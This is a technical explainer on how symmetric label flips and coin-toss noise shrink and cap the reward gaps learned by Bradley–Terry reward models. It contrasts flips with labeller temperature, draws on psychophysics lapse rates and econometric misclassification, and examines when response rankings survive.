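# How symmetric label noise distorts Bradley–Terry reward model estimates

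## What does a Bradley–Terry reward model estimate, and what is a flipped label?

A reward model is a program, usually a neural network, that scores responses so that better ones get higher numbers. Developers of language models use one in reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, the reward model learns to score responses from these comparisons, and the language model is then trained further to produce responses that score well. Each comparison gives a label of the form "response A is better than response B". Some labels are wrong because the labeller misread a response, clicked the wrong button or did not read at all. These errors are called label noise. The noise is symmetric when an error is equally likely whichever response the labeller really preferred. The effect of label noise on the learned scores depends on the statistical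 model that connects scores to labels, which for reward models is usually the Bradley–Terry model.

*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces the model to a 1929 paper by Zermelo, who wanted to rate the "playing strengths" of tournament players, and to Bradley and Terry, who formalised it in 1952. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used it to train agents for Atari games and simulated robots from human judgements of short video clips. Reward models for language models are trained in much the same way.

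### From comparisons to rewards

Write Δ for the reward gap: the true reward of the first response minus that of the second. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that a labeller prefers the first response with probability

σ(Δ) = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ)).

Here σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. It equals 1/2 at Δ = 0, so two equally good responses each win half the time. The better response wins 73.1% of comparisons at a gap of 1 and 88.1% at a gap of 2. Even at a gap of 5, it loses about 7 comparisons in 1,000.

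The formula can also be inverted to find the reward gap from a preference probability. If p is the probability that labellers prefer the first response, the Bradley–Terry model makes the reward gap equal to the log-odds of p, which are log(p/(1−p)) with the natural logarithm. If labellers choose the first response 73.1% of the time, the odds are 0.731/0.269, or about 2.72, so the reward gap is log(2.72), or about 1.

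The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards. Adding 10 to every reward leaves each preference probability unchanged, so no number of comparisons can determine where zero lies. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the distribution of the data determines it uniquely, so the absolute level of a Bradley–Terry reward is not identifiable. Rewards for language models are even less constrained, because labellers compare responses to the same prompt. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, proves that adding a different constant for each prompt leaves every preference probability unchanged. A score of 7 for an answer about cooking and 3 for an answer about law therefore doesn't show that the first answer is better.

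The unit of reward is also a convention. In its general form, the model divides every reward gap by a positive temperature T before applying the logistic function. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses this form to simulate labellers of varying reliability. Doubling T has the same effect as halving every gap. If a simulated labeller gets a pair right 90% of the time at T = 1, it gets the pair right only 75% of the time at T = 2. Nobody could tell from the labels alone whether the labeller had become more erratic or the two options more alike. The usual choice is T = 1, which makes one unit of reward the difference in quality at which the better response wins 73.1% of comparisons.

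The same unit is used in the study of games. Jerdee and Newman (2023), in *Luck, skill, and depth of competition in games and social hierarchies*, define one "level" of skill as the difference at which the stronger player wins 73% of the time, and note that the backgammon champion William Robertie proposed nearly the same measure in 1980. In both games and reward models, the unit is defined by how random the outcomes are, so extra randomness from any source, including careless labelling, can change the size of the rewards a model learns.

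### What the training loss recovers

Training adjusts a reward function r until its gaps predict the labels well. For each comparison the loss is

−log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)),

and the training procedure minimises the average over the data. If the model places the chosen response ahead by 1, the loss on that comparison is 0.31; if it places the chosen response behind by 1, the loss is 1.31. Zhao describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Logistic regression is the standard statistical method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome, and it works by estimating log-odds, which is the role that the reward gap plays here.

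Suppose many labellers compare the same two responses, and a share p̃ of the recorded labels, called the observed preference rate, favours the first. If the model assigns the pair a gap of d, the slope of the average loss with respect to d is σ(d) − p̃. The loss is lowest where this slope is zero, so σ(d) = p̃ and d equals the log-odds of p̃. This value of d is the fitted gap, Δ̃. With 731 labels for the first response and 269 for the second, Δ̃ is 1. The average loss there is 0.58 rather than zero, because no reward function can predict which individual comparisons will favour the weaker response. A model that treats every pair as a tie has an average loss of 0.69.

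Real preference data seldom contain many labels for one pair, and the network has to generalise across prompts. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar prove a broader result that covers this case in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026). If some reward function available to the model reproduces all the preference probabilities in the recorded data, then minimising the loss with unlimited data recovers those probabilities. Otherwise, it gives the closest fit, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence (a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another), with more weight on pairs that labellers compare more often. Most earlier theory concerns how well one can recover true scores. This guarantee concerns the recorded data and holds whatever produced them, so it still applies when some labels are wrong, but a model that fits those data perfectly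 has fitted the errors as well.

### Disagreement without error

Even if a labeller makes no labelling errors, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that 26.9% of the labels for a pair with Δ = 1 will favour the worse response. One interpretation is that each time someone reads a response, they form an impression equal to its true reward plus a random disturbance, then choose the response that made the better impression. If the disturbances are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the probability of choosing the first response is exactly σ(Δ). Fang and colleagues give this interpretation for rankings of any number of items, including pairs. In practice, the disturbance represents many factors, such as the ambiguity, fatigue, expertise and disagreement about values that Zhao mentions.

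A label is flipped when, after the labeller has formed a preference, the reverse of that preference is recorded. The flip rate, ε, is the probability that this happens. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for reinforcement learning from preferences, separates flips from randomness in the preference itself. Its simulated teachers first draw a preference at random from a model of the Bradley–Terry kind, then reverse it with probability ε in a separate step meant to represent mistakes.

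Suppose Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1. In 1,000 comparisons, labellers prefer the better response 731 times on average and the worse one 269 times. Flips reverse a tenth of each group, about 73 labels in the first and 27 in the second. This leaves 685 labels for the better response and 315 for the worse, so the share of labels that go against the true order rises from 26.9% to 31.5%.

Of those 315 contradicting labels, 242 (more than three quarters) accurately record what somebody preferred, and only 73 are flipped. The other 27 of the 100 flipped labels point to the better response. An engineer who knew the true order and deleted every label that contradicted it would therefore lose 242 accurate labels and keep 27 flipped ones. This would also ruin the estimate, because the remaining labels would be unanimous and their log-odds infinite.

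Labels that contradict the true reward order can be very common even when no labels are flipped. In one experiment, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) drew 300,000 labels from the Bradley–Terry model, and 33.6% of them differed from what a noiseless comparison of the rewards would give. If all the pairs had the same reward gap, a gap of about 0.68 would produce that share.

The literature uses these terms loosely. The experiment just described is called "preference noise" but contains no flips, and the simulated labeller who is right 90% of the time at T = 1 makes none either. *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) introduces noisy preference pairs as "incorrect and ambiguous", which covers both kinds of randomness, but its formal model includes only flips. A reported noise rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which kind it counts.

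### The flip equation

The model of Chowdhury and colleagues is the standard one. They wrote it down for direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model, but the treatment of flips carries over unchanged. A recorded label can favour the first response in two ways. Either the labeller preferred the first response and no flip occurred, which has probability (1−ε)σ(Δ), or the labeller preferred the second and a flip did occur, which has probability ε(1−σ(Δ)). Adding the two gives the observed preference rate under symmetric noise:

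p̃ = ε + (1−2ε)σ(Δ).

For Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, this is 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.731 = 0.685, as in the count above. The equation compresses the logistic curve vertically, so p̃ ranges from ε to 1−ε instead of from 0 to 1, but it still equals 1/2 when the responses are equally good. At ε = 1/2 the curve is flat and the labels carry no information about the rewards. Above 1/2, the labels would favor the worse response on average, so analyses usually assume a flip rate below 1/2.

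The share of recorded labels that favour the worse response is then:

| Reward gap Δ | No flips | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 37.8% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 29.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 11.9% | 15.7% | 19.5% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 5.6% | 10.5% |

A flip rate of 10% barely changes the label proportions on close pairs, because flips in one direction largely cancel flips in the other. On lopsided pairs, almost all flips go in the same direction, so few cancel, and nearly all the labels favoring the lower-reward response are flips. Since p̃ is closer to 1/2 than σ(Δ) is, the fitted gap is smaller than the true gap, by an amount that depends on the true gap.

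The equation also assumes that ε is the same for every pair and does not depend on which response the labeller preferred. If labellers' mistakes more often favour the longer response, for example, the noise is asymmetric and needs a different equation.

### Coin tosses

Many authors describe careless labelling in another way: with some probability α the labeller does not judge at all and tosses a fair coin, and otherwise follows the Bradley–Terry model. The probability of a label for the first response is then

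α/2 + (1−α)σ(Δ).

This is the flip equation with ε = α/2. A fair coin contradicts the labeller's preference half the time, so tossing one in a share α of cases reverses the label in a share α/2 of them. A labeller who guesses on 20% of comparisons therefore produces labels with the same distribution as one who judges every pair but misclicks on 10%. The remedies differ (more attention for the first, a better interface for the second), but the difference doesn't affect reward estimation. The factor of two is easy to miss when comparing papers, since "10% noise" may mean 10% random answers or 10% reversed ones.

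Christiano and colleagues used the coin-toss version in their 2017 work. Instead of using the Bradley–Terry probability directly, they assumed a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random, which corresponds to a flip rate of 5%. They reasoned that human raters have a constant probability of error, which does not decay to zero as the difference in reward becomes extreme. The plain model does not account for this. If a reward model scores one clip 10 higher than the other and the label favors the lower-scoring clip, the ordinary loss on that comparison is about 10, so a single mistaken label can strongly affect the fit. With the 10% allowance, no predicted probability can fall below 0.05, so the loss on any one label cannot exceed about 3. The 10% figure was an assumed input to the fit.

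Jerdee and Newman estimate α, which they call luck, as the fraction of contests that chance alone decides. They distinguish it from the upsets that the ordinary Bradley–Terry model already allows. Across a range of data sets, they found little sign of luck in sports and games, where upsets happen mostly because players are closely matched. In human and animal social hierarchies, they often found a nonzero chance that even a heavy underdog wins.

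The formula has since been applied to choices made by language models. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, asked seven open-weight models to choose between jokes, between potential victims of a car accident, between cities by population and between isotopes by half-life. Because the models often declined to choose, and sometimes stated that they were picking at random, the researchers added the coin-toss term and called the result a noise-augmented Bradley–Terry model. This did not fully explain the choices, which formed cycles (A over B, B over C, C over A) more often than random variation around any single ordering would produce. In most cases, a mixture of several orderings, each with its own α, predicted unseen choices at least as well as one ordering with the coin-toss term.

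## How much does a symmetric flip shrink a reward gap, and is that a temperature change?

When the true reward gap is 1 and 10% of labels are flipped, the better response wins 68.5% of the recorded labels. The log-odds of 68.5% are 0.78, so a reward model that does not account for flips learns a gap of 0.78 instead of 1. Flips shrink large gaps by a much greater proportion than small ones, so their effect is not equivalent to a higher labeller temperature. A higher temperature would shrink every gap by the same proportion, which would hardly matter because it would only change the unit of the rewards.

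### The fitted gap

The calculation is easiest in terms of the margin, meaning the share of labels for the first response minus the share for the second. Without flips the margin is 2σ(Δ) − 1. Each flip moves a label from one side to the other, and the flip equation gives a recorded margin of

2p̃ − 1 = (1−2ε)(2σ(Δ) − 1).

Symmetric flips at rate ε multiply the preference margin by 1−2ε, regardless of the reward gap Δ. At Δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, the margin falls from 46.2 percentage points to 37.0.

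The last step is to turn margins back into gaps. The quantity 2σ(Δ) − 1 equals tanh(Δ/2), where tanh, the hyperbolic tangent, is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1. The fitted gap is the log-odds of p̃, so the same identity makes the recorded margin equal to tanh(Δ̃/2). Write artanh for the inverse of tanh, and the fitted gap is

Δ̃ = 2 artanh((1−2ε) tanh(Δ/2)).

The table gives the fitted gap for three flip rates, assuming unlimited labels for each pair.

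| True gap Δ | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 1.68 | 1.42 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 2.65 | 2.05 | 1.32 |
| Ceiling | 2.94 | 2.20 | 1.39 |

At a flip rate of 10%, a gap of 0.5 shrinks to 79% of its size and a gap of 4 shrinks to 51%. For very small gaps, tanh and artanh are both nearly linear, so the formula reduces to Δ̃ ≈ (1−2ε)Δ. This is the least shrinkage possible at a given flip rate, because larger gaps lose a larger share of their size.

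For very large gaps, tanh(Δ/2) approaches 1, the observed preference rate approaches 1−ε, and the fitted gap approaches

log((1−ε)/ε).

When labels are flipped with probability ε, no pair's fitted gap can exceed log((1 − ε)/ε). With 10% flips, a true gap of 4 becomes 2.05 and a true gap of 40 becomes 2.20, so a reward model would barely distinguish a poor answer from a catastrophic one when each is compared with the same good answer. Even with 1% flips, the limit is 4.60, which hardly affects a gap of 2 (it becomes 1.93) but cuts a gap of 8 to 4.56.

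At ε = 1/2 every fitted gap is zero, and above 1/2 the factor 1−2ε is negative. A flip rate of 90% produces the same gaps as a flip rate of 10%, but with their signs reversed.

Someone who knew the flip rate could undo the shrinkage by solving the formula for the true gap:

Δ = 2 artanh(tanh(Δ̃/2)/(1−2ε)).

Dividing the fitted gaps by 1−2ε corrects small gaps well but leaves large ones too small. At ε = 0.1, it restores a true gap of 0.5 almost perfectly but brings a true gap of 4 back only to 2.56. The exact correction works for gaps of any size, but it is very sensitive to errors in the observed preference rate when that rate is near its ceiling of 90%. True gaps of 4 and 5 give observed rates of 88.6% and 89.5%, so an error of one percentage point can change the estimated gap by a whole unit of reward. With few labels, the observed rate can also exceed 90% by chance, and then the exact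 correction has no solution.

### Equal effects on probabilities, unequal effects on gaps

Economists met the same problem in surveys, where people misreport whether they changed jobs or received a benefit. Hausman (2001), in *Mismeasured Variables in Econometric Analysis*, explains that random errors in the outcome of an ordinary linear regression usually leave the estimated coefficients correct on average and only make them less precise. Errors in a yes-or-no outcome behave differently because they can only turn a true "yes" into a "no" or a true "no" into a "yes". The more often a response truly wins, the more of the errors count against it, which pulls its recorded win rate towards 1/2. Chatterjee, Bandyopadhyay and Adhya (2016), in *Pseudo-likelihood and bootstrapped pseudo-likelihood inference in logistic regression model with misclassified responses*, warn that ignoring such errors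 in logistic regression can severely bias the estimates towards zero.

*Misclassification of the dependent variable in a discrete-response setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) gives the best-known result on the size of the effect. A marginal effect is the change in the probability of a "yes" when an explanatory variable rises slightly. The result allows different error probabilities for a true "yes" and a true "no", but requires both to be constant across people. Every marginal effect in the recorded data then equals the true one multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error probabilities. The signs stay correct as long as that sum is less than 1.

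Under symmetric flips the two probabilities are both ε, so the factor is 1−2ε and the condition is ε < 1/2. In the Bradley–Terry model with ε = 0.1, raising the reward gap by 0.1 near a tie raises the true win rate by about 2.5 percentage points and the recorded rate by 2.0. At a gap of 4, the same increase raises them by 0.18 and 0.14 points. In both cases the recorded rise is 0.8 times the true rise.

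Flips make the recorded win probability change 0.8 times as much as the true one at every gap, but how much they shrink the reward gap depends on its size. Reward gaps are log-odds, and a small change in a probability p changes its log-odds by that amount divided by p(1−p). At a true gap of 4, flips lower the win rate from 98.2% to 88.6%, which raises p(1−p) from 0.018 to 0.101, so each percentage point changes the log-odds far less. Combined with the factor of 0.8, this means that near a true gap of 4, the fitted gap grows by only 0.14 for each extra unit of true gap.

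Meyer and Mittag (2014), in *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models*, point out more generally that the 1998 result relates two sets of true probabilities and need not carry over to coefficients estimated with a model that ignores the errors. They tested this using American households' survey answers about food stamps, a welfare benefit, which they could check against administrative records. They treated the records as the truth and added random errors at the rates they had found in the surveys, independently of household characteristics.

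In one survey, the error rates were 2.4% for non-recipients and 26% for recipients, so the 1998 factor predicts a loss of 28%. A linear probability model treats the probability as a linear function of the explanatory variables, so its coefficients are also its marginal effects. Its two precisely estimated coefficients shrank by 28% and 29%. The same coefficients shrank by only 21% and 22% in a probit model, which replaces the logistic curve with a very similar one based on the normal distribution. In a second survey, where the predicted loss was 42%, the coefficients shrank by about 42% in the linear model and by 32% to 33% in the probit model.

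The probit coefficients shrank by nearly equal proportions within each survey, but Meyer and Mittag caution that this may not generalise. The coefficients also shrank by less than the factor predicts, whereas symmetric flips always shrink a reward gap by at least a fraction 2ε. This can happen because the survey errors were mostly in one direction, and such errors can move a recorded rate away from 1/2, while symmetric flips can only move it closer.

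Hausman reports that in simulations from the 1998 paper, as little as 2% misclassification produced significant bias even in large samples. In a reward model, the damage from a 2% flip rate would depend on the size of the reward gap in each pair. A gap of 1 shrinks only to 0.95, but a gap of 5 shrinks to 3.61.

### Flips against temperature

Like symmetric flips, a higher temperature brings labels closer to 50–50 and makes a model trained on those labels at T = 1 learn gaps that are too small, but the mechanism is different. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) note in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* that Gumbel disturbances of scale b give a win probability of σ(gap/b), so temperature is the amount of scatter in labellers' impressions. More scatter makes close calls harder, but a labeller with moderately noisy impressions will still almost never prefer gibberish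 to a good answer. A symmetric flip happens after the labeller has formed a preference, so it is equally likely however large the gap is.

With labellers at temperature T, the fitted gap is Δ/T for every pair. Flips shrink the smallest gaps by a factor of 1−2ε, so the two kinds of noise agree near ties when

T = 1/(1−2ε).

At ε = 0.1 the matching temperature is 1.25. The next table compares the two.

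| True gap | Fitted gap, 10% flips | Fitted gap, T = 1.25 | Better response wins, 10% flips | Better response wins, T = 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 59.8% | 59.9% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 68.5% | 69.0% |
| 2 | 1.42 | 1.60 | 80.5% | 83.2% |
| 4 | 2.05 | 3.20 | 88.6% | 96.1% |
| 8 | 2.19 | 6.40 | 90.0% | 99.8% |

The two columns of win rates differ by at most half a percentage point up to a gap of 1. They separate quickly at larger gaps because flipping caps the win rate below 100%, while under a temperature change the win rate still approaches 100% as the gap grows, however high the temperature.

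Flips and temperature agree closely at small gaps because the logistic curve is nearly straight there. Chatterjee and colleagues point out that a straight line approximates the curve well while the probability stays between 0.1 and 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap between about −2.2 and 2.2. If the curve were a straight line through the tie point, flips and temperature would both reduce its slope and have no other effect. Their effects differ only because the curve bends, so a data set of evenly matched pairs contains very little information for distinguishing a flip rate from a temperature.

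A temperature change also keeps reward gaps additive. If A beats B by 2 and B beats C by 2, then A beats C by 4, and dividing all three gaps by 1.25 preserves the sum. With 10% flips, the fitted gaps are 1.42, 1.42 and 2.05. The first two add up to about 2.8, not 2.05, so no single set of scores can match all three pairs.

If an analyst fits a temperature T to labels containing 10% flips, assuming that temperature is the only problem, the best value depends on the pairs. It is 1.29 if every pair has a true gap of 1, and 1.95 if every pair has a true gap of 4. Two teams that hired the same labellers but chose different pairs would therefore report different temperatures. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, minimising the usual loss gives 1.83. The analyst would then assign the close pairs a gap of 0.55, well below the 0.78 that their own labels support, because flips on the lopsided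 pairs raise the fitted temperature for every pair, including the close ones, where flips do little harm.

It is also possible to go the other way and ask what flips would imitate a temperature exactly. The flip rate has to vary with the gap. Setting ε + (1−2ε)σ(Δ) equal to σ(Δ/T) and solving for ε gives

ε(Δ) = (σ(Δ) − σ(Δ/T))/(2σ(Δ) − 1).

For T = 2, the required flip rate approaches 0.25 as the gap approaches zero, and falls to 0.235 at a gap of 1, 0.20 at 2, 0.10 at 4 and 0.02 at 8. At an exact tie the formula gives 0/0, and any flip rate works because flipping a 50/50 label leaves its probabilities unchanged. A labeller at T = 2 therefore produces labels with the same probabilities as a labeller at T = 1 who misclicks on nearly a quarter of the close calls and almost never on the obvious ones. For T = 1.25, the rate falls from 0.10 near a tie to 0.02 at a gap of 4.

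The main question about a group of labellers is whether their errors become rarer as the choice becomes easier. Errors of judgement presumably do, but there is no obvious reason for misclicks, misread instructions or swapped spreadsheet columns to become rarer. Most labelling projects will have both kinds of error.

### Lapse rates in psychophysics

Psychophysics, the study of how perception depends on physical stimuli, has dealt with this mixture for a long time. A typical experiment shows an observer faint patterns of varying contrast and measures how accuracy improves as the contrast rises. Observers sometimes blink or lose attention, and then get even the easiest trial wrong. Psychophysicists call the rate of such errors the lapse rate. In 2001 Wichmann and Hill, in *The psychometric function I*, described accuracy at stimulus level x by the curve

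γ + (1−γ−λ)F(x),

where γ is the accuracy without any signal, λ is the lapse rate and F rises from 0 to 1. When the observer has to choose between two alternatives, γ is 1/2. If F is tanh(Δ/2) and λ is ε, this is exactly the flip equation for the share of labels that favour the better response. A symmetric flip rate is a lapse rate under another name.

Many experimenters had assumed a lapse rate of zero. Wichmann and Hill show the effect of this assumption with an example of six blocks of 50 trials. After the observer has answered the first 49 trials of the easiest block correctly, the fitted curve has a slope of 1.045 at its midpoint. On the last trial the observer blinks and guesses wrong, so accuracy in that block drops from 100% to 98%. A new fit that still assumes no lapses has a slope of 0.560, so one wrong answer in 300 has nearly halved the estimated sharpness of the observer's vision.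 If the fit also allows a small lapse rate, the slope is 1.062, almost unchanged, and the estimated lapse rate is 1.4%.

This happens because an error on an easy trial carries a heavy penalty, the same penalty that Christiano and colleagues guarded against with their 10% allowance for random responses. If the curve has to rise to 100%, the only way to reduce the penalty is to make the entire curve shallower. In reward model terms, lapses show up as a higher temperature when the fit has no lapse rate.

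The blink example uses an unusually easy block, so Wichmann and Hill also simulated experiments with seven more typical sets of stimulus levels, lapse rates from 0 to 5% and between 120 and 960 trials, running 2,000 simulations for each combination. Fits that assumed no lapses underestimated the slope by as much as 30%. The bias was worst in designs that included easy trials, where underlying accuracy was close to perfect. Collecting more trials reduced the random error but not the bias, which made a false conclusion more likely.

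Letting the fit choose a lapse rate between 0 and 6% removed nearly all the bias in experiments with 480 trials or more. With only 120 trials, some designs still gave slightly biased slopes. The estimated lapse rate itself was often poor, since lapses are rare and only those on easy trials are noticeable, but the slopes were accurate anyway. Fixing the lapse rate at a small value worked less well, giving good estimates only when that value was within about one percentage point of the true one. One of the two researchers regularly found that the best-fitting rate for a single observer varied between 0 and 5% across data sets. This is a reason for caution about the fixed allowance that Christiano and colleagues used, because the gaps will be right only if the labellers' real flip rate is close to the assumed 5%.

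A free lapse rate also has a drawback, because the data may not separate it from the slope. The documentation of Palamedes Toolbox, a software package for fitting these curves, includes an example in which a curve without lapses and a curve with a lapse rate of 0.1 fit the same data about equally well, because a steeper slope can make up for a lower ceiling. Easy trials distinguish the two curves, and they are also the trials that distort the fit when it ignores lapses.

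The comparison only partly applies to reward models. An experimenter knows the contrast of each pattern and only has to estimate a curve with two or three parameters, whereas a reward model has to learn the gaps themselves. A flexible network can shrink the gap on one lopsided pair without shrinking the others.

### How simulated labellers make mistakes

Researchers who study noisy preferences often use simulated labellers, because nobody knows the true rewards behind a human label. An existing reward model, usually called the gold model, supplies the "true" rewards, and a program generates labels with errors. Some programs produce the errors with a temperature and others with flips, and this choice affects what the results can show.

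Sun and colleagues model label noise with a temperature. Their labeller prefers the better response with probability σ(βΔ), where Δ is the reward gap and β, which they call annotation quality, is the reciprocal of the temperature. They varied β from 0.5 to 10 (temperatures from 2 down to 0.1), which lowered the share of wrong labels from 38% to 5%. Using 40,000 labels in each case, they compared Bradley–Terry reward models with models that predict from a single response whether it won its comparison. The Bradley–Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, and the alternative models were more robust as errors increased. The errors cluster on pairs with similar rewards. No labeller in the experiment gets obvious pairs wrong at a steady rate, so the results don't show how a ceiling on labeller accuracy affects either method.

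With a temperature, the error rate depends on both the labeller and the responses. Sun and colleagues calculate it for normally distributed rewards. The labeller gets 67.5% of pairs right when β² times the variance of the rewards is 1, and 84.3% when it is 10. More varied responses raise accuracy just as a better labeller would, and accuracy can get arbitrarily close to 100%. Adding a 10% flip rate to the same labeller would reduce the two figures to 64.0% and 77.4%, and would cap accuracy at 90% however varied the responses were.

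Sun and colleagues use this argument to recommend comparing responses to different prompts, which tend to differ more in reward than two responses to the same prompt. Their proof assumes that the rewards of responses to each prompt follow a symmetric distribution with a single peak. Its only assumption about the labeller is that accuracy rises with the reward gap at a diminishing rate. This remains true with symmetric flips, so the recommendation still holds, but flips multiply the gain in accuracy by 1−2ε.

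The simulated teachers in *B-Pref* can have both Bradley–Terry noise and label flips, but its standard tests use only one at a time. The "Stoc" teacher follows the Bradley–Terry model at T = 1 with no flips, while the "Mistake" teacher always picks the better behaviour before 10% of its labels are flipped. *RIME* (2024), a later study of learning from noisy preferences, describes the same "Mistake" teacher.

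The "Mistake" teacher is a more extreme case than the usual flip equation, which adds flips to Bradley–Terry randomness. Before the flips, this teacher always prefers the better behaviour, however close the pair. After them, the better behaviour wins 90% of the time on every pair, so the fitted gap is always 2.20. The labels for a single pair therefore show which behaviour is better but not by how much. Results with this teacher can't show how flips distort the relative sizes of gaps, because the labels contained no information about those sizes even before the flips.

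Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024) compare the two kinds of error directly in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*. They built one labeller that reverses the gold model's preference at a fixed rate, one that picks the higher-scoring response with probability σ(gap/T), and one that adds normally distributed errors to the gold model's scores before comparing them. They adjusted each labeller to produce the same share of wrong labels. For a 20% error rate, the σ(gap/T) labeller needed a temperature of 0.90 on summaries of Reddit posts but only 0.53 on dialogue responses. A temperature is meaningful only relative to the scale of the rewards it divides, so the gold model's scores must have been further apart on the summaries.

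Gao and colleagues then used direct preference optimisation to train a language model with 770 million parameters on each set of labels. They measured the win rate, which is how often the gold model scored the trained model's output above the output of the same model before this training. At equal error rates, win rates did not differ significantly between the three kinds of noise on either task. They conclude that the amount of noise matters, but not its type.

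That conclusion probably holds for the outcome they measured, but it doesn't extend to the size of the rewards. Below an error rate of 50%, both random flips and temperature leave the better response with a majority of the labels on every pair, and the win rate counts only which of two outputs the gold model scores higher, not by how much. The same error rate can affect the reward gaps very differently depending on its cause. Gao and colleagues cite a finding that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences on one benchmark were wrong. If flips caused all of those errors, no fitted gap could exceed 1.45 at a 19% error rate or 0.53 at 37%, whereas errors caused by temperature would impose no ceiling.

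## Does the ranking of responses survive?

As long as the flip rate is below 1/2, symmetric flips never change which of two responses wins the majority of recorded labels. But a reward model gives each response a single score, and those scores have to fit many comparisons at once. If labellers compare every pair of responses equally often, the scores learned from unlimited data still rank the responses correctly. If they compare only some pairs, a flip rate of 10% can put a worse response above a better one, even when the model reproduces every recorded preference rate exactly.

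For some purposes only the ranking matters, and Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only needs to put responses in the right order. Someone who generates ten answers and keeps the highest-scoring one will still keep the same answer if the gaps between scores shrink, but may keep the wrong one if the order changes.

### Fitted gaps do not add up

Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the flip rate is 10%. The fitted gap is 0.776 for A over B and for B over C, where the true gap is 1, and 1.416 for A over C, where the true gap is 2. All three fitted gaps have the right sign. But the two smaller gaps add up to 1.552, not 1.416, so no set of scores for A, B and C can produce all three.

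The conflict arises because there are more preference rates than free scores to fit them. Fang and colleagues point out that n items have n(n−1)/2 pairwise probabilities, but the Bradley–Terry model has only n−1 free parameters. Ten responses, for example, have 45 rates and nine free scores. The rates must therefore satisfy extra constraints for the model to fit them all. Labels that follow the model satisfy these constraints automatically but flipped labels do not, so additivity is a possible test for flips.

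Flips don't create cycles, though. The observed preference rate rises with the true gap, so if A is better than B and B is better than C, A's share of labels against C is at least as large as A's share against B or B's share against C. Fang and colleagues call this strong stochastic transitivity. The cycles that Chawla and colleagues found in the choices of language models therefore cannot come from symmetric flips or coin tosses around a single ordering, except by chance in a small sample.

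When no scores match all the recorded rates, training settles on a compromise. Minimising the usual loss is a form of maximum likelihood, which means choosing the scores that make the recorded labels most probable. With unlimited data, these are the scores with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the recorded rates. For a pair with an observed preference rate p̃ and a predicted rate q, the divergence is

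D = p̃ log(p̃/q) + (1−p̃) log((1−p̃)/(1−q)).

The Kullback–Leibler divergence D between the noisy label probability p̃ and the model's prediction q is zero when q equals p̃ and positive otherwise. The average loss on the pair is −p̃ log q − (1−p̃) log(1−q), which equals D plus a term that depends only on p̃. Since the model can change only D, minimising the loss over all pairs means minimising the average divergence. For example, if the better response wins 73.1% of the labels, predicting a tie gives a divergence of 0.11, so the loss is 0.11 above its minimum.

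If labellers compare the three pairs equally often, symmetry makes the steps from C to B and from B to A the same size. Call this size d. The best fit satisfies

σ(d) + σ(2d) = 0.685 + 0.805,

where the numbers on the right are A's observed preference rates against B and C. The solution is d ≈ 0.736, so the model puts A 1.472 above C. It predicts that the better response wins 67.6% of the labels on each close pair, where the recorded share is 68.5%, and 81.3% on the wide pair, where the recorded share is 80.5%. The errors are under one percentage point, and the order is right.

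The compromise depends on the mix of comparisons. If nearly all of them are between A and C, each step shrinks towards 0.708, half of 1.416. If almost none are, each step grows towards 0.776. In *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023) point out more generally that the best-fitting reward depends on the system that generated the responses, because each score summarises comparisons with the other responses in the data. If the labels follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, this dependence disappears because the true gaps fit any set of comparisons. Munos and colleagues propose replacing the reward model with a preference model, which takes both responses as input and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model could reproduce all three rates here, but the rates would still include the effect of the flipped labels.

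Near-duplicate responses show the same effect. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes a proof that adding a near-copy of one response can substantially change the rewards that a Bradley–Terry model learns for the others. The proof concerns people who disagree, but label flips alone can also cause this change. If labellers compare all pairs equally often and the pool contains very many near-copies of C, most comparisons involving A or B are against copies of C. The learned gap between A and B then approaches 1.416 − 0.776 = 0.640. With many near-copies of A instead, it approaches 0.776. The true gap is 1 in both cases, and the model would recover it if there were no flips.

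### Why equal comparison preserves the order

Suppose labellers compare every pair of n responses equally often. We can then group the comparisons into rounds, with each pair compared once per round. Let W be a response's expected number of wins per round without flips, and W̃ its expected number of recorded wins per round with them. The proof must connect the fitted scores to W̃, W̃ to W, and W to the true rewards.

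At the lowest average loss, a small change in any one score brings no improvement. For response i, with fitted score r_i, this condition is

Σ σ(r_i − r_j) = W̃_i,

where the sum runs over all the other responses j. The model therefore predicts exactly as many wins for each response as the labels record. Now add 1/2 to both sides, as if each response also played itself and tied. The sum on the left then runs over the same n scores for every response, so it is one function, evaluated at r_i. This function is increasing because σ is. A response with more recorded wins must therefore have a higher fitted score.

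Flips change the expected number of wins in a simple way. Each response plays n−1 comparisons per round, and applying the flip equation to each of them gives

W̃_i = (n−1)ε + (1−2ε)W_i.

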